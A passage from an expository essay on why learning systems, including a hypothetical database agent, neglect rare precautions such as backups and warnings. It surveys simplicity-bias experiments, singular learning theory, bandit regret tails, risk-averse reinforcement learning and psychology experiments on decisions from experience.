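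The researchers then retrained the robots' policies with more weight on critical moments. The average success rate on four simulated tasks rose from 48.5% to 61.5%, although peg insertion did not improve. Policies trained on a quarter of the data, chosen for its critical moments, succeeded 54% of the time, more often than policies trained on all the data with equal weights. In 25 trials per task on a real robot arm, the reweighting raised success from 56% to 76% at stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% at hanging up a roll of tape.

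The results support the idea that equal weighting wastes effort on unimportant moments. They are weaker evidence about rare needs, since every successful demonstration of hammering includes the moment before the grip. The method also requires the robot to practise failing, which would be harmful with live databases. Most importantly, Ciftci and colleagues point out that it cannot supply behaviour that is missing from the demonstrations. If they contain no warnings, giving warnings ten times the weight has no effect.

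### A test with handwritten digits

Marty and colleagues tested whether neural networks switch rules at the predicted amounts of data. Their networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more. The digit's shape determined the answer, but its colour was also a clue. In the main version of the test, colour indicated the right answer in 75% of images and the wrong one in the rest. Colour is easier to learn than shape, much as "run the change" is simpler than the rule with an exception.

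To calculate the switch point, the researchers needed the description length of each rule. They trained a network on images in which only one clue was informative, and added up how much worse it predicted each new example than the fully trained network did. By this measure, a clue is simple if a network learns it from few examples. They then trained fresh networks on ordinary images, with training sets of many sizes. To find out which clue a network relied on, they shuffled each clue among the test images and measured how far accuracy fell.

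The networks relied on colour when they had little data and switched to shape when they had more. The researchers repeated the comparison at different levels of clue reliability and complexity, and the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks abandoned colour sooner when it was less reliable, as the formula predicts.

This agreement is partly built in, because the researchers measured a clue's complexity by how fast a network learned it. But they measured each clue on its own, and the measure still helped predict when a network would use a clue that competed with another. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers, and the clues were easy to separate. Near the switch point, the networks used a mix of both clues instead of changing abruptly. A real agent might likewise go through a stage of stopping at some warnings but not others.

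The agent might also follow neither rule. Marty and colleagues note that when data are very scarce, memorising the examples can be simpler than stating any general rule. An agent that had seen one warning could then learn to stop only at that exact message in that exact log, and pass every test on its training data without learning to stop at other warnings.

### When less data favours the more robust rule

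A second version of the experiment produced the opposite result. The researchers made colour useless on its own by having it match the answer in half of the images. They also made shape less reliable, so that it gave the right answer only 85% of the time. They then added a watermark to each image, a pattern in the last column of pixels drawn from one of two banks of 50. The bank determined what the colour meant, so red meant a high digit with one bank and a low digit with the other. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could get every answer right, but it would fail on images with new watermarks.

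Here the simpler rule, which relied on shape, was the robust one. The networks used it when they had moderate amounts of data but switched to the watermarks when they had large amounts. Enlarging the banks made the watermark rule longer and delayed the switch. Limiting the data therefore kept the networks on the rule that would still work elsewhere.

The same could happen to the database agent. Suppose that in one job in 1,000, the experts recognize a warning as harmless by its code and carry on. The rule "stop at every warning" then makes a 10-bit mistake in that job, which averages 0.01 bits per demonstration. If a list of the harmless codes takes another 100 bits, the agent will add it after about 10,000 demonstrations. Below about 440 demonstrations the agent ignores all warnings, between 440 and 10,000 it stops at all of them, and above 10,000 it stops at all except those on the list.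 If the developers then moved the agent to another company, where the same codes meant something serious, an agent trained on more than 10,000 demonstrations would carry on past those warnings, while one trained on between 440 and 10,000 would stop.

A learner that prefers simple rules is therefore more likely to neglect a precaution when it is an exception to a simple routine, and more likely to keep it when skipping it would require a more complicated rule.

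### Complexity and regret in reinforcement learning

A neural network encodes its rule in the values of its weights, and many settings of the weights produce nearly the same behaviour. The larger the share of settings that produce a behaviour, the fewer bits it takes to specify that behaviour, because the weights can be set less precisely.

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, makes this precise. As ε shrinks, the share of all possible settings that perform within ε of a given solution shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of the solution's complexity. With n examples, the data support a precision of about 1/n. The length needed to specify the solution is the negative logarithm of the share at that precision, or about λ log n. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025)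 proved that a two-part message can achieve this length to leading order. They also estimated λ for language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that models with higher estimates were generally harder to compress, which suggests that λ reflects a real property of large networks.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to agents that learn from rewards. They considered an idealised learner that spreads its belief over all possible weights and favours those with low estimated regret. After n trajectories, each a record of one complete job, the learner's preference for a region of similar policies depends on a quantity called free energy,

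F = n G + λ log n

where G is the estimated regret of the best policy in the region. The learner concentrates on the region with the lowest free energy. This formula has the same structure as the two-part message, with regret in place of surprise and λ log n in place of the rule's length.

Take a simple policy and a more complex one with less regret. If their complexities differ by Δλ and their regrets by ΔG, the learner switches to the complex policy at a critical sample size n* that satisfies

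n* / log n* = Δλ / ΔG

If the loss of 500 units counts as 1 point, an agent that ignores the warnings in 1% of jobs has about 0.01 points more regret per job than one that obeys them. If obeying them adds 2 to the complexity, the ratio of added complexity to added regret is 200, and n* is about 1,460 trajectories.

Unlike surprise, regret depends on the size of the loss. If a learner lost 50 units instead of 500 by ignoring a warning, the regret difference would be about 0.001 points, and the learner would need almost 20,000 trajectories before it preferred to stop. An imitation learner would need 400 demonstrations in both cases. A reward that includes the loss therefore makes a learner adopt the most important precautions sooner, although it still neglects them for a time.

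The figure of 1,460 should not be taken literally, because it depends on how much a unit of regret counts in the learner's beliefs. If the calculation had used the original units, the regret difference would have been about 5, and the formula would have favoured obeying warnings at every sample size. The formula is also an approximation for large n, so it is more useful for comparing precautions on the same scale than for predicting when an agent will learn one.

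### The opposing staircases

Elliott and colleagues looked for these switches in a real network, which they trained to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on a grid of 11 by 11 open squares. In the setting they studied most closely, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the other 60%. The mouse received more reward the sooner it reached the cheese.

The network's policy stayed nearly the same for long periods and changed quickly in between. At first, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, regardless of where the cheese was. Then it headed reliably for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way. Later, it went straight to the cheese.

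At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimated complexity rose. Across 25 training runs, the complexity averaged about 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. Plotted over time, regret steps down as complexity steps up, a pattern the researchers call "opposing staircases". In some other settings the network skipped the middle stage.

If the researchers had stopped training in the middle stage, the agent would have looked competent whenever the cheese was in the corner and often missed it elsewhere, as the theory predicts for a learner with too little experience. But the cheese was away from the corner in more than half of the episodes, so the experiment shows complex policies replacing simple ones, rather than a learner neglecting a need that arises once in a hundred cases. In earlier experiments with similar mazes, the situations that distinguish a simple policy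 from a complex one were much rarer.

### When a lucky job beats the best policy

The free-energy theorem assumes that no possible trajectory earns more than the best expected return from its starting state. Many precautions violate this assumption. Elliott and colleagues prove that the assumption holds if the environment always responds to an action in the same way and the agent can represent an optimal policy.

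Stopping at a reliable warning satisfies the assumption if the warning is visible from the start. The agent can then expect at best −1 unit in a job with a warning and 0 in a job without one, and no job can turn out better than that.

Backups violate it. The best policy makes a backup every time and earns −1. An agent that skips the backup earns 0 in the 99% of jobs without a failure, 1 unit more than the best policy. In the other 1%, it earns −500, which is 499 units less. Skipping is worse on average, but it looks better in almost every individual job.

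Treating the coming failure as a hidden feature of the starting state does not solve the problem. The best possible return would then be 0 for a sound change and −1 for a doomed one, and no job could do better. But the theorem also requires a policy that achieves those returns, and an agent has no such policy if it cannot tell doomed changes from sound ones.

Warnings that are usually false cause the same difficulty. If only one in a hundred is right, an agent that carries on usually comes to no harm and does better than one that stops. The assumption also fails if warnings arise by chance during a job. The best expected return at the start of the job is then −0.01 units, and every job without a warning earns more than that.

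The theorem therefore fits triggered precautions with reliable signs much better than standing ones. The formula has no proof for standing precautions such as backups, and Elliott and colleagues list the extension to chance events as an open problem. This gap does not show that agents will neglect backups for longer than the formula predicts. Even for reliable warnings, the comparison requires a further condition on the simple policy that ignores them. The researchers prove this condition for optimal policies, but anyone applying the formula to another policy has to check it separately.

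### From the ideal learner to actual training

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mathematics to warn that even a perfect specification may not produce the intended behaviour. Under such a specification, the intended behaviour fits the training data best, and an ideal learner with unlimited data would find it. With only n examples, the learner may prefer a simplified version that fits slightly worse, as long as n/log n is below the difference in complexity divided by the difference in loss.

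They expect this to matter because human values involve many special cases. A model can use a simple heuristic that meets a specification on most inputs and fails on the rest. They add that compressing a trained model to run on a phone or a robot may make the problem worse, since this gives up some accuracy to reduce complexity. A precaution that applies in 1% of cases would be an obvious candidate for removal, although theirs is a position paper and does not test this.

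The argument is weakest in moving from the ideal learner to actual training. The ideal learner compares every possible setting of the weights at once. Real networks learn by gradient descent, which starts from one setting and improves it in small steps, so it can get stuck where the ideal learner would not, or reach a solution to which the ideal learner assigns low probability. Both Pepin Lehalleur et al. and Elliott et al. say that the relation between the ideal learner and actual training is unproved.

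The evidence for a connection is that real training sometimes goes through the stages the theory predicts, as the mouse did. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite another case, in which small transformers, the type of network behind language models, learned to fit lines to examples in their input. The networks first approached a simple solution that worked on new problems, then moved to a more complex one that had memorised the training problems. The theory predicts this order, but like the watermark test, the case does not support the idea that simpler means less reliable.

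These comparisons use more training as a stand-in for more data. The mouse met new episodes at every step, so its training time and its experience grew together. A developer who trains a model on 78 demonstrations may go through them many times, and the theory leaves unclear whether ten passes count as 78 examples or 780. If repetition counted fully, the developer could overcome the simplicity preference just by training longer. Otherwise, further passes might only help the model memorise the few warnings it had.

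The strength of the preference also depends on the network's design. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the activation function, the simple operation that each unit in a network applies to its input. The common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and favours simple functions. The researchers used a second training process to find better activation functions for more than 20 datasets. For classifying images, the new activation functions barely improved on ReLU. For tables of mixed data, such as dates and categories, they helped networks learn more complex functions and match decision trees, an older method that usually does better on such data.

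Teney and colleagues explain the difference by how abruptly the right answer changes. Similar images usually have the same label, but in a table a small change in one column can reverse the answer. A job log with a warning is closer to the table, because one line that differs from the routine completely changes the correct action. A network designed to favour smooth, simple functions may therefore need more examples to learn such a precaution than one designed to handle sudden exceptions.

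## Theory: learning from rewards when accidents are rare

An agent that learns from rewards partly decides what data it gets, and it can learn from those rewards what a backup is worth only if it goes without one. Rare accidents are already hard to measure, and one accident can change the agent's behaviour so much that it stops collecting data on them.

### How noisy an estimated accident cost is

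Suppose the agent makes n changes without backups and averages its losses. Each change loses L with probability p and nothing otherwise, so the true average loss is pL and the standard deviation of a single result is L√(p(1 − p)). Averaging n independent results divides the standard deviation by √n. As a share of the true average, the standard error of the estimate is therefore

√( (1 − p) / (np) )

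The loss L cancels out, so making the accident worse does not reduce the relative error. At a failure rate of 1%, the relative standard error after 78 changes is 113%. The true average loss is 5 units per change, so the typical error is 5.6 units. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes 9,900 changes, in which the agent would lose about 99 databases.

The agent can manage with less precision, because it only has to learn whether skipping a backup loses more reward on average than the 1 unit lost by making one. A standard error of 2 units, half the difference between 5 and 1, would usually be enough. Reaching it still takes about 620 changes and six lost databases.

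Common events are much easier to measure. If an agent fails at half of its routine jobs, 100 jobs are enough to estimate the rate to within 10%. Developers who judge an agent by its routine work may therefore stop training it long before it has a usable estimate of the loss from accidents.

Researchers call rewards sparse when only a few episodes, or complete attempts at a task, include the reward that matters. If a warning triggers a precaution, a learner can learn the precaution's value only from jobs with a warning. If warnings appear in 1% of jobs and only 1% of warnings are right, estimating the average loss from ignoring a warning to within 10% takes 9,900 warnings, or about 990,000 jobs.

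Uneventful jobs do more harm in the case of backups, because each one favours skipping the backup by 1 unit. Many reinforcement learning methods make an action more or less likely in proportion to the reward it earned. In 100 typical jobs, 99 push the agent slightly towards skipping and one pushes it towards backups 499 times as strongly. The total push is towards backups, but 46% of batches of 78 jobs contain no failure and push only towards skipping.

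### Why good averages allow very bad runs

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, in which the learner sees only the payoff of the option it chose. The learner has to explore options it knows little about while exploiting the one that looks best. Its regret is now the total shortfall over all T rounds. One common method, the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, adds a bonus to each option's average payoff and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the learner tries that option more often.

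Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that the average regret of any learner that does reasonably well across a class of problems must grow at least in proportion to log T. Several algorithms achieve this minimum, but Fan and Glynn showed in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (2021) that these algorithms occasionally do extremely badly. For many kinds of payoff, the chance that total regret exceeds x is roughly 1/x over a wide range of x. If that were exact, runs with regret between 1,000 and 10,000 would contribute as much to the average as the much more common runs with regret between 100 and 1,000.

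The cause is early bad luck with the best option. An algorithm with the lowest possible average regret tries an option that looks inferior only about log T times in T rounds, so a short series of low payoffs can keep the best option looking inferior. With 10,000 rounds, log T is about 9. If each payoff has an even chance of being low, nine low payoffs in a row happen about once in 500 runs. A poor option is much less likely to keep looking too good, because the algorithm keeps choosing it and the misleadingly high payoffs would have to continue for thousands of rounds.

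When the failure rate is 1%, the backup is the better option, and in the simple example it always means a loss of exactly 1 unit, so its results can't be unlucky. Skipping looks good until the first failure. The chance of no failure is 37% after 100 skipped backups but 0.004% after 1,000. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, calculated how likely bad runs are when payoffs can take only a limited number of values, as they do here. Their formula does not imply a heavy tail, meaning a substantial chance of very large regret, when the best option always has the same payoff.

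Real backups, however, do not all reduce the reward by the same amount. Suppose a backup usually reduces it by 1 unit, but the agent's first one hangs and reduces it by 20. The agent then skips backups and finds that skipping reduces the reward by 5 units per job on average. Since 5 is less than 20, an agent that simply compares averages keeps skipping backups and losing databases. Its estimate of the loss from accidents is accurate, but it never makes the second backup that would show that the first was unusual.

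### What protection costs

A learner can make large regrets less likely by exploring more. Fan and Glynn calculated that multiplying exploration by 1 + b also multiplies the average regret by 1 + b, but lowers the chance of a regret above x to roughly 1/x^(1+b) or less. Ignoring constants, doubling exploration doubles the average regret but reduces the chance of a regret above 1,000 from about one in a thousand to about one in a million.

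The extra exploration also protects against wrong assumptions about noise. A UCB algorithm needs an estimate of how much payoffs vary, which is easy to get wrong when accidents are rare. In a log of uneventful changes, the loss from skipping backups never varies, although a 1% chance of losing 500 units gives a standard deviation of about 50. Fan and Glynn show that if payoffs are normally distributed and their true variance is twice the assumed one, the chance of regret above x falls only as 1/√x, and average regret grows almost as fast as √T.

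Clustered accidents have a similar effect. In one of Fan and Glynn's examples, the best option succeeds 80% of the time and the next best 70%. If the results are independent, the chance that regret exceeds x falls as 1/x^1.34. If the best option instead succeeds 50% of the time after a failure and 87.5% of the time after a success, its average is still 80%, but the chance falls only as 1/x^0.58.

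Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, proved that the conflict is general. If a learner's average regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every fixed problem, very bad runs cannot become exponentially rare. They can if the learner is designed instead to keep its average regret on the hardest problems near √T. The researchers achieved this by changing the UCB bonus. After n tries of an option, the usual bonus is proportional to √(ln T / n), and theirs is proportional to √(T ln T) / n. The new bonus is larger at first and shrinks faster, so the learner explores more early on and settles on one option later.

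They tested the new rule on two options with average payoffs of 0.2 and 0.8, in 5,000 simulated runs of 500 rounds each. Always choosing the better option would earn 400 on average. At the best of four settings, the usual UCB rule averaged 390 and the new one 393. At the lowest setting, the usual rule averaged 350, and a noticeable group of runs earned only about 100, as much as always choosing the worse option would. The new rule had almost no such runs. But with four options and the highest setting, the new rule averaged 310, compared with 369 for the usual rule.

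In *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023), Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu later worked out the best possible trade-off between average regret and the risk of very bad runs. If a learner knows T in advance and accepts an average regret of order T^β on a fixed problem, the chance of a much larger regret can fall roughly as e^(−T^β). If it does not know T, the chance of a regret above x falls only as e^(−x^β). For 10,000 rounds, β = 1/2 and a regret of 1,000, the exponent is about 100 if the learner knows T and about 32 if it does not, again ignoring constants. A database agent rarely knows how many changes it will make, so it would usually have the weaker protection.

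### The hot stove effect

An accident can also make a learner too careful. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) proposed that people and organisations may seem to dislike risk because of the way they learn. They repeat what has worked and avoid what has hurt them, so they learn nothing more about the options they avoid. Denrell and March called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

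A learner therefore corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates, because it keeps choosing the options it overrates and avoids the ones it underrates. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extended the theory to learners that choose a disappointing option less often but don't abandon it. The very bad runs that Fan and Glynn describe arise in the same way, when a learner has early bad luck with the best option.

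Suppose an agent starts by skipping backups and switches to them for good once its average loss from skipping exceeds 1 unit. At a failure rate of 1%, its first failure comes after 100 changes on average. More than 99% of such agents have their first failure within 500 changes, which is early enough to push the average loss above 1 unit. The agent falls about 400 units short of the best policy before it switches, and no further behind afterwards. A single failure is therefore enough to correct its neglect, as long as it doesn't forget the accident.

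Suppose the failure rate is only 0.1%. An agent that skips the backup then loses 0.5 units per change on average, less than the 1 unit it loses by backing up, so it should skip. But about 39% of agents have their first failure early enough to switch to backing up every time. An agent whose 20th change fails has an average loss of 25 units from skipping, and would need to skip the backup on 480 more changes without a failure to bring that average down to 1. Because it now always backs up, its average never falls. Over 10,000 changes, it loses about 5,000 units more than if it had kept skipping.

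So if accidents are survivable and the agent keeps learning, its rewards tend to correct neglect but not excessive caution. If learning from little data always led to neglect, we would expect the opposite. But many agents stop learning when their developers finish training them. An agent that stops after 78 changes without backups has a 46% chance of never having seen a failure. If it hasn't seen one, it will keep skipping backups no matter how many databases it later loses.

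### Losses that cannot be undone

The agent can learn from its first accident only if it keeps working afterwards. Suppose instead that losing a database ends its deployment. After 78 changes at a failure rate of 1%, 54% of agents have had a failure and been removed, and the other 46% have perfect records. Those records would be the same if the failure rate were 0.1% or 10%, although fewer agents would be left at the higher rate. An agent that learns only from its own rewards will conclude that skipping backups is harmless, and become more confident the longer it survives.

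Developers can avoid the problem by pooling the records of all their agents, including those that failed. A thousand agents working under these conditions would produce about 540 failures, more than enough to show that backups are worthwhile. If the developers kept only the records of agents that completed their 78 changes, they would have 36,000 changes without a failure and would wrongly conclude, with great confidence, that backups are not worthwhile.

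The bandit results also assume that every option stays available in the next round, whatever the learner does. Under that assumption, exploring more protects the learner well. For the database agent, exploring means skipping backups to see what happens, which is sensible on a test copy but reckless on a live database that nobody can restore. The agent has to learn about irreversible losses from a simulator, from other agents' accidents or from what people tell it.

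### Training on the worst outcomes

A developer can also change the objective so that rare disasters count for more. One such objective is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. If an agent skips backups and 1% of changes fail, the worst 5% of jobs include the 1% that lose 500 units and another 4% that lose nothing, so their average loss is 100 units, compared with 1 unit if the agent always makes backups.

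When the need rate p is below α, skipping the precaution loses an average of pL/α in the worst fraction α of cases, so the precaution is worth taking when p exceeds αc/L. With α at 5%, the break-even rate for the backup falls from 0.2% to 0.01%. This criterion suits an owner who would be ruined by a single large loss.

The new objective cannot make up for a lack of accidents in the data. If an agent makes 78 changes without a failure, the worst 5% of its jobs look just like the rest, and skipping the precaution still seems harmless.

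The objective also uses data inefficiently. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) explains that standard methods run a batch of episodes but adjust the policy using only the worst fraction α of them. With α at 5%, they use only 20 episodes from a batch of 400. The agent therefore needs about 1/α times as many episodes as it would to optimise the ordinary average, or 20 times as many with α at 5% and 100 times as many with α at 1%.

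Discarding the better episodes has another disadvantage, which the researchers call blindness to success. They demonstrated it in a simulated maze where the agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point per step, up to 32. A short path leads through a zone that a guard watches in 20% of episodes, and when the guard is watching, the agent loses 32 points on average for crossing it. The short path gives the best average result, while a longer path around the zone is best for the worst 5% of episodes.

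The standard CVaR method never learned to take the long path. During training, the agent took it in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but those episodes scored too well to be among the worst 5%, so the method did not use them. In most training steps, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in any of the worst episodes, and each scored −32. The method adjusts the policy according to how far each of these episodes falls below the cutoff for the worst 5%. Since they all scored exactly at the cutoff in those steps, it made no adjustment.

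Larger batches do not help. Greenberg and colleagues proved that if the lowest 25% of outcomes are identical and α is 5%, an agent training on batches of 400 has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of escaping within a million steps. The database agent could get stuck in the same way if its developers gave every unfinished job the same lowest score and it left a quarter of its jobs unfinished. The jobs in which a backup saved the database would then never affect its training.

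The researchers' remedy has two parts. Training begins with all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst share, so the agent can learn from its successes first. A separate program also makes dangerous conditions more common, for example by placing the guard in the maze more often, and the training gives those episodes less weight to compensate. The agent learned the short path with the gradual narrowing alone, and it still failed to learn from its successes with the more frequent danger alone. It learned the long path when training combined the two.

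They also tested the method in a driving game, where the agent had to follow an erratic car closely for 30 seconds. The car in front chose an action at random 20 times per episode, with a 0.2% chance of braking hard each time, so it braked hard in about 4% of episodes. The new method reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the other methods. Its agent kept a larger distance from the car in front, a standing precaution, and avoided the rare accidents that an agent trained on the ordinary average had.

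Making accidents more common in training can greatly reduce the noise in estimates of the harm they do. Suppose developers use a simulator to raise the failure rate from 1% to 20% and give each failure one twentieth of its normal weight. The relative standard error is then √((1 − 0.2)/(0.2n)), which is 23% after 78 changes instead of 113%. Reducing it to 10% takes 400 changes instead of 9,900. But developers need some control over the training conditions, and the conditions they vary have to include the dangerous ones.

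### Why a limited mind should imagine disasters

Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making*, make a similar argument about thinking. A person deciding whether to take a risk can imagine only a few possible outcomes before time runs out. If the person imagines outcomes as often as they really occur, rare disasters will hardly ever come to mind. The person would have to imagine 51 rounds of Russian roulette to be 99.99% sure of thinking of death at least once, and almost 700,000 outcomes to have an even chance of considering a one-in-a-million disaster.

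They therefore propose that people should imagine an outcome with a probability proportional to

p(o) × |u(o)|

where p(o) is the probability of outcome o and u(o) is how much better or worse the action would turn out than the alternative. To compensate, the person gives each imagined outcome a weight of 1/|u(o)|. The resulting estimate is somewhat biased when it rests on few imagined outcomes, but it varies much less than an estimate from representative ones. When there are two options, the rule reduces to counting which one does better in more of the imagined cases.

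Skipping a backup is 1 unit better than making one in 99% of cases and 499 units worse in 1%. Multiplying each probability by the size of its payoff difference gives 0.99 and 4.99, so the agent should imagine a failure 83% of the time. If it imagines three cases and follows the majority, it makes the backup 93% of the time. With three representative cases, it would do so 3% of the time.

The agent imagines a failure half the time when the failure rate equals the break-even rate of 0.2%, and less often when the rate is lower, so the method does not favour every precaution. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the agent imagines a failure 33% of the time, and three imagined cases lead to an unnecessary backup in 26% of decisions. Representative cases would lead to one in 0.3% of decisions. The method therefore produces more unnecessary precautions than representative cases would, but far fewer missed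 ones.

The argument applies only if the agent already knows that the event can happen and roughly how bad it would be. Lieder and colleagues consider agents that lack time to think about known possibilities, rather than agents that lack experience. An agent that copies frequencies from a log without failures gives failure a probability of zero. It multiplies even an enormous loss by zero, so it will never imagine a failure, however long it thinks. If it instead uses the 1.25% probability that Laplace's rule gives after 78 changes without a failure, it should imagine a failure 86% of the time.

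## Experiments with people who learn risks from experience

People often learn about a risk as the database agent does, by taking it and seeing what happens. Psychologists call a choice based on such evidence a decision from experience, and a choice based on stated odds a decision from description. Backing up a hard drive is usually a decision from experience, because few computer owners know how often drives fail. For more than 20 years, researchers have compared the two kinds of decision to find out whether people give rare events less weight when they learn the odds from experience.

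### Free sampling and repeated choice

Most of these experiments replace real precautions with two unmarked buttons on a screen. Each button has its own fixed odds of winning or losing points, which participants must learn from experience. In the free-sampling design, they press the buttons as often as they like without winning or losing anything, then make one choice that counts. In the repeated-choice design, every press wins or loses points. Some of these experiments show only the result of the chosen button, while others also show what the other button would have given. Showing both results rules out the hot stove effect, because participants keep learning about an option after they stop choosing it.

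In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues used free sampling with 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half read the odds and half sampled. Each student faced three of six problems, so 25 people in each group answered each problem. Each point was worth 2 cents.

| Option with the better average | Alternative | Chose the better average after reading the odds | Chose the better average after sampling |
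|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The third problem is like a standing precaution. Accepting a sure loss of 3 avoids a 10% chance of losing 32. The precaution is just worth taking, because the break-even chance is 3/32, or 9.4%. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took it, compared with 28% of those who learned the odds by sampling.

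In the fourth problem, the rare event is a good one, a 20% chance of losing nothing. Accepting the sure loss of 3 is again slightly better on average, but this time the students who sampled accepted it twice as often as those who read the odds. They seem to have given little weight to the chance of losing nothing. Neglecting rare events can therefore make people more careful when the rare event is good and less careful when it is bad.

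The students stopped sampling early, after a median of 15 presses, or about seven per button. By the no-instance formula, seven presses have a 48% chance of missing a loss that occurs 10% of the time. In the third problem, 12 of the 25 students who sampled saw the large loss less often than its true rate implied. All 12 took the risk, compared with six of the other 13. Across the six problems, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than expected.

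The order of the results also mattered. Hertwig and his co-authors split each student's sample in half and, for each half, predicted that the student would choose the button with the better average. Predictions from the later half were right for 75% of choices, and those from the earlier half for 59%. Giving extra weight to recent results in effect makes a small sample even smaller, and a rare event is unlikely to be among the last few results.

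### How large the gap is

Researchers call the difference between the two groups' choices the description-experience gap. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people in free-sampling experiments. Choices implying less weight on the rare event were 9.7 percentage points more common among people who sampled than among people who read the odds. A second measure of the gap gave 13.4 points.

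The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain and the other risky. When both were risky, it nearly disappeared on the first measure, perhaps because both options then often contain rare events whose effects cancel out. Deciding whether to make a backup is a problem of the first kind, because it is a choice between a certain small loss and a risk. In such problems, the gap was also larger for rarer events. But researchers in this field count events with a probability of up to 20% as rare, which includes events far more common than a failed database change.

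Small samples were the largest cause. When one option was certain, people pressed the buttons a median of 14 times in total. In 36% of all choices after free sampling, at least one possible outcome had never appeared, usually the rare one.

People often chose sensibly given what they had seen. They typically chose the option with the better average in their sample 89% of the time when the sample was missing an outcome, and 66% of the time when it contained every outcome. People who read the odds typically chose the option with the better average only 55% of the time, partly because their choices were harder. Small samples tend to exaggerate the difference between two options, which made choosing easier for people who learned from experience.

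### The dispute over sampling error

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that the 2004 experiment had revealed a property of small samples rather than of people. Prospect theory is Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose when they know the odds, and it holds that people give small probabilities too much weight. Fox and Hadar reanalysed the choices of the students who had sampled. The theory predicted only 27% of these choices when applied to the true odds, but 69% when applied to the frequencies each student had seen. That was slightly more than the 63% it predicted for students who had read the odds.

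They also repeated the experiment with 46 students, who estimated how often they had seen each outcome. These estimates were accurate, with a typical error of 6 percentage points, but many of the students had not seen the rare event.

Fox and Hadar illustrated the point with the last problem in the table. If 100 people press each button eight times, about 82 of them never see the 32-point win, which has a 2.5% chance on each press. About 73 see one button give nothing every time and the other sometimes give 3 points. Almost any theory predicts that they will choose the second. The 69% is therefore good evidence that people respond to their own samples, but weak evidence that they give extra weight to the rare events they do see.

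If small samples were the only cause, larger samples should close the gap. Hau, Pleskac and colleagues (2008) tested this in *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice*. They used the same six problems and compared three groups of students in Basel with 110 students who read the odds. The last column of the table gives the results for the problem that resembles a precaution.

| Group | Median number of presses | Samples without the rare event | Average gap | Chose the sure loss of 3 over a 10% chance of losing 32 |
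|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 11 | 50% | 27 points | 11% |
| Stakes ten times higher | 33 | 25% | 13 points | 36% |
| 100 presses required | 100 | 10% | 17 points | 30% |
| Read the odds | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | 37% |

The average gap halved when people sampled three times as much, but it did not shrink further when they sampled 100 times. In the precaution problem, however, the gap nearly closed, and neither group with larger samples differed significantly from the students who read the odds. With only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The comparison with readers is also imperfect, because the readers took part online and the researchers played out only one reader's choices for money.

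Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, removed sampling error. They offered 121 students in the Boston area choices such as a 10% chance of $40 or a 90% chance of a smaller prize, which they first adjusted for each student until the two options seemed about equally attractive. One group then read the odds again. The other group drew all 100 balls from each of two boxes, one at a time, and could keep a tally, so it had complete information. This group chose the rarer prize only 38% of the time, compared with 56% for the group that read the odds.

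From their collected data, Wulff and colleagues picked out 3,681 choices in which people had happened to see each outcome about as often as its true odds implied. The gap remained, including in five of the six most common problems. A gap can therefore arise without sampling error, although sampling error alone is enough to produce one.

*An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap* (Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer, 2020) reports an experiment at the University of Nottingham designed to separate the remaining causes. In it, 198 people valued bets on decks of 40 coloured cards. One group read the odds. Another turned over the whole deck, knew it was the whole deck and could see a record of the cards while choosing. Two more groups turned over every card, but one had no record and the other did not know it had seen the whole deck. The last group turned over only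 18 cards.

The overall gap was 9.35 points, close to the average in the meta-analysis. The researchers then compared the groups to isolate each possible cause. Only one, a sample with too few of the rare cards, had a statistically significant effect by itself.

They also fitted a model to estimate how much weight people gave to each probability. In one deck, 39 cards paid £16 and one paid nothing, so the chance of getting nothing was 2.5%. People who read the odds acted as if it were about 16%, and people who had turned over the whole deck and had the record acted as if it were about 10%. People who turned over 18 cards without finding the card that paid nothing acted as if the chance were about 0.1%.

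### How the results fit together

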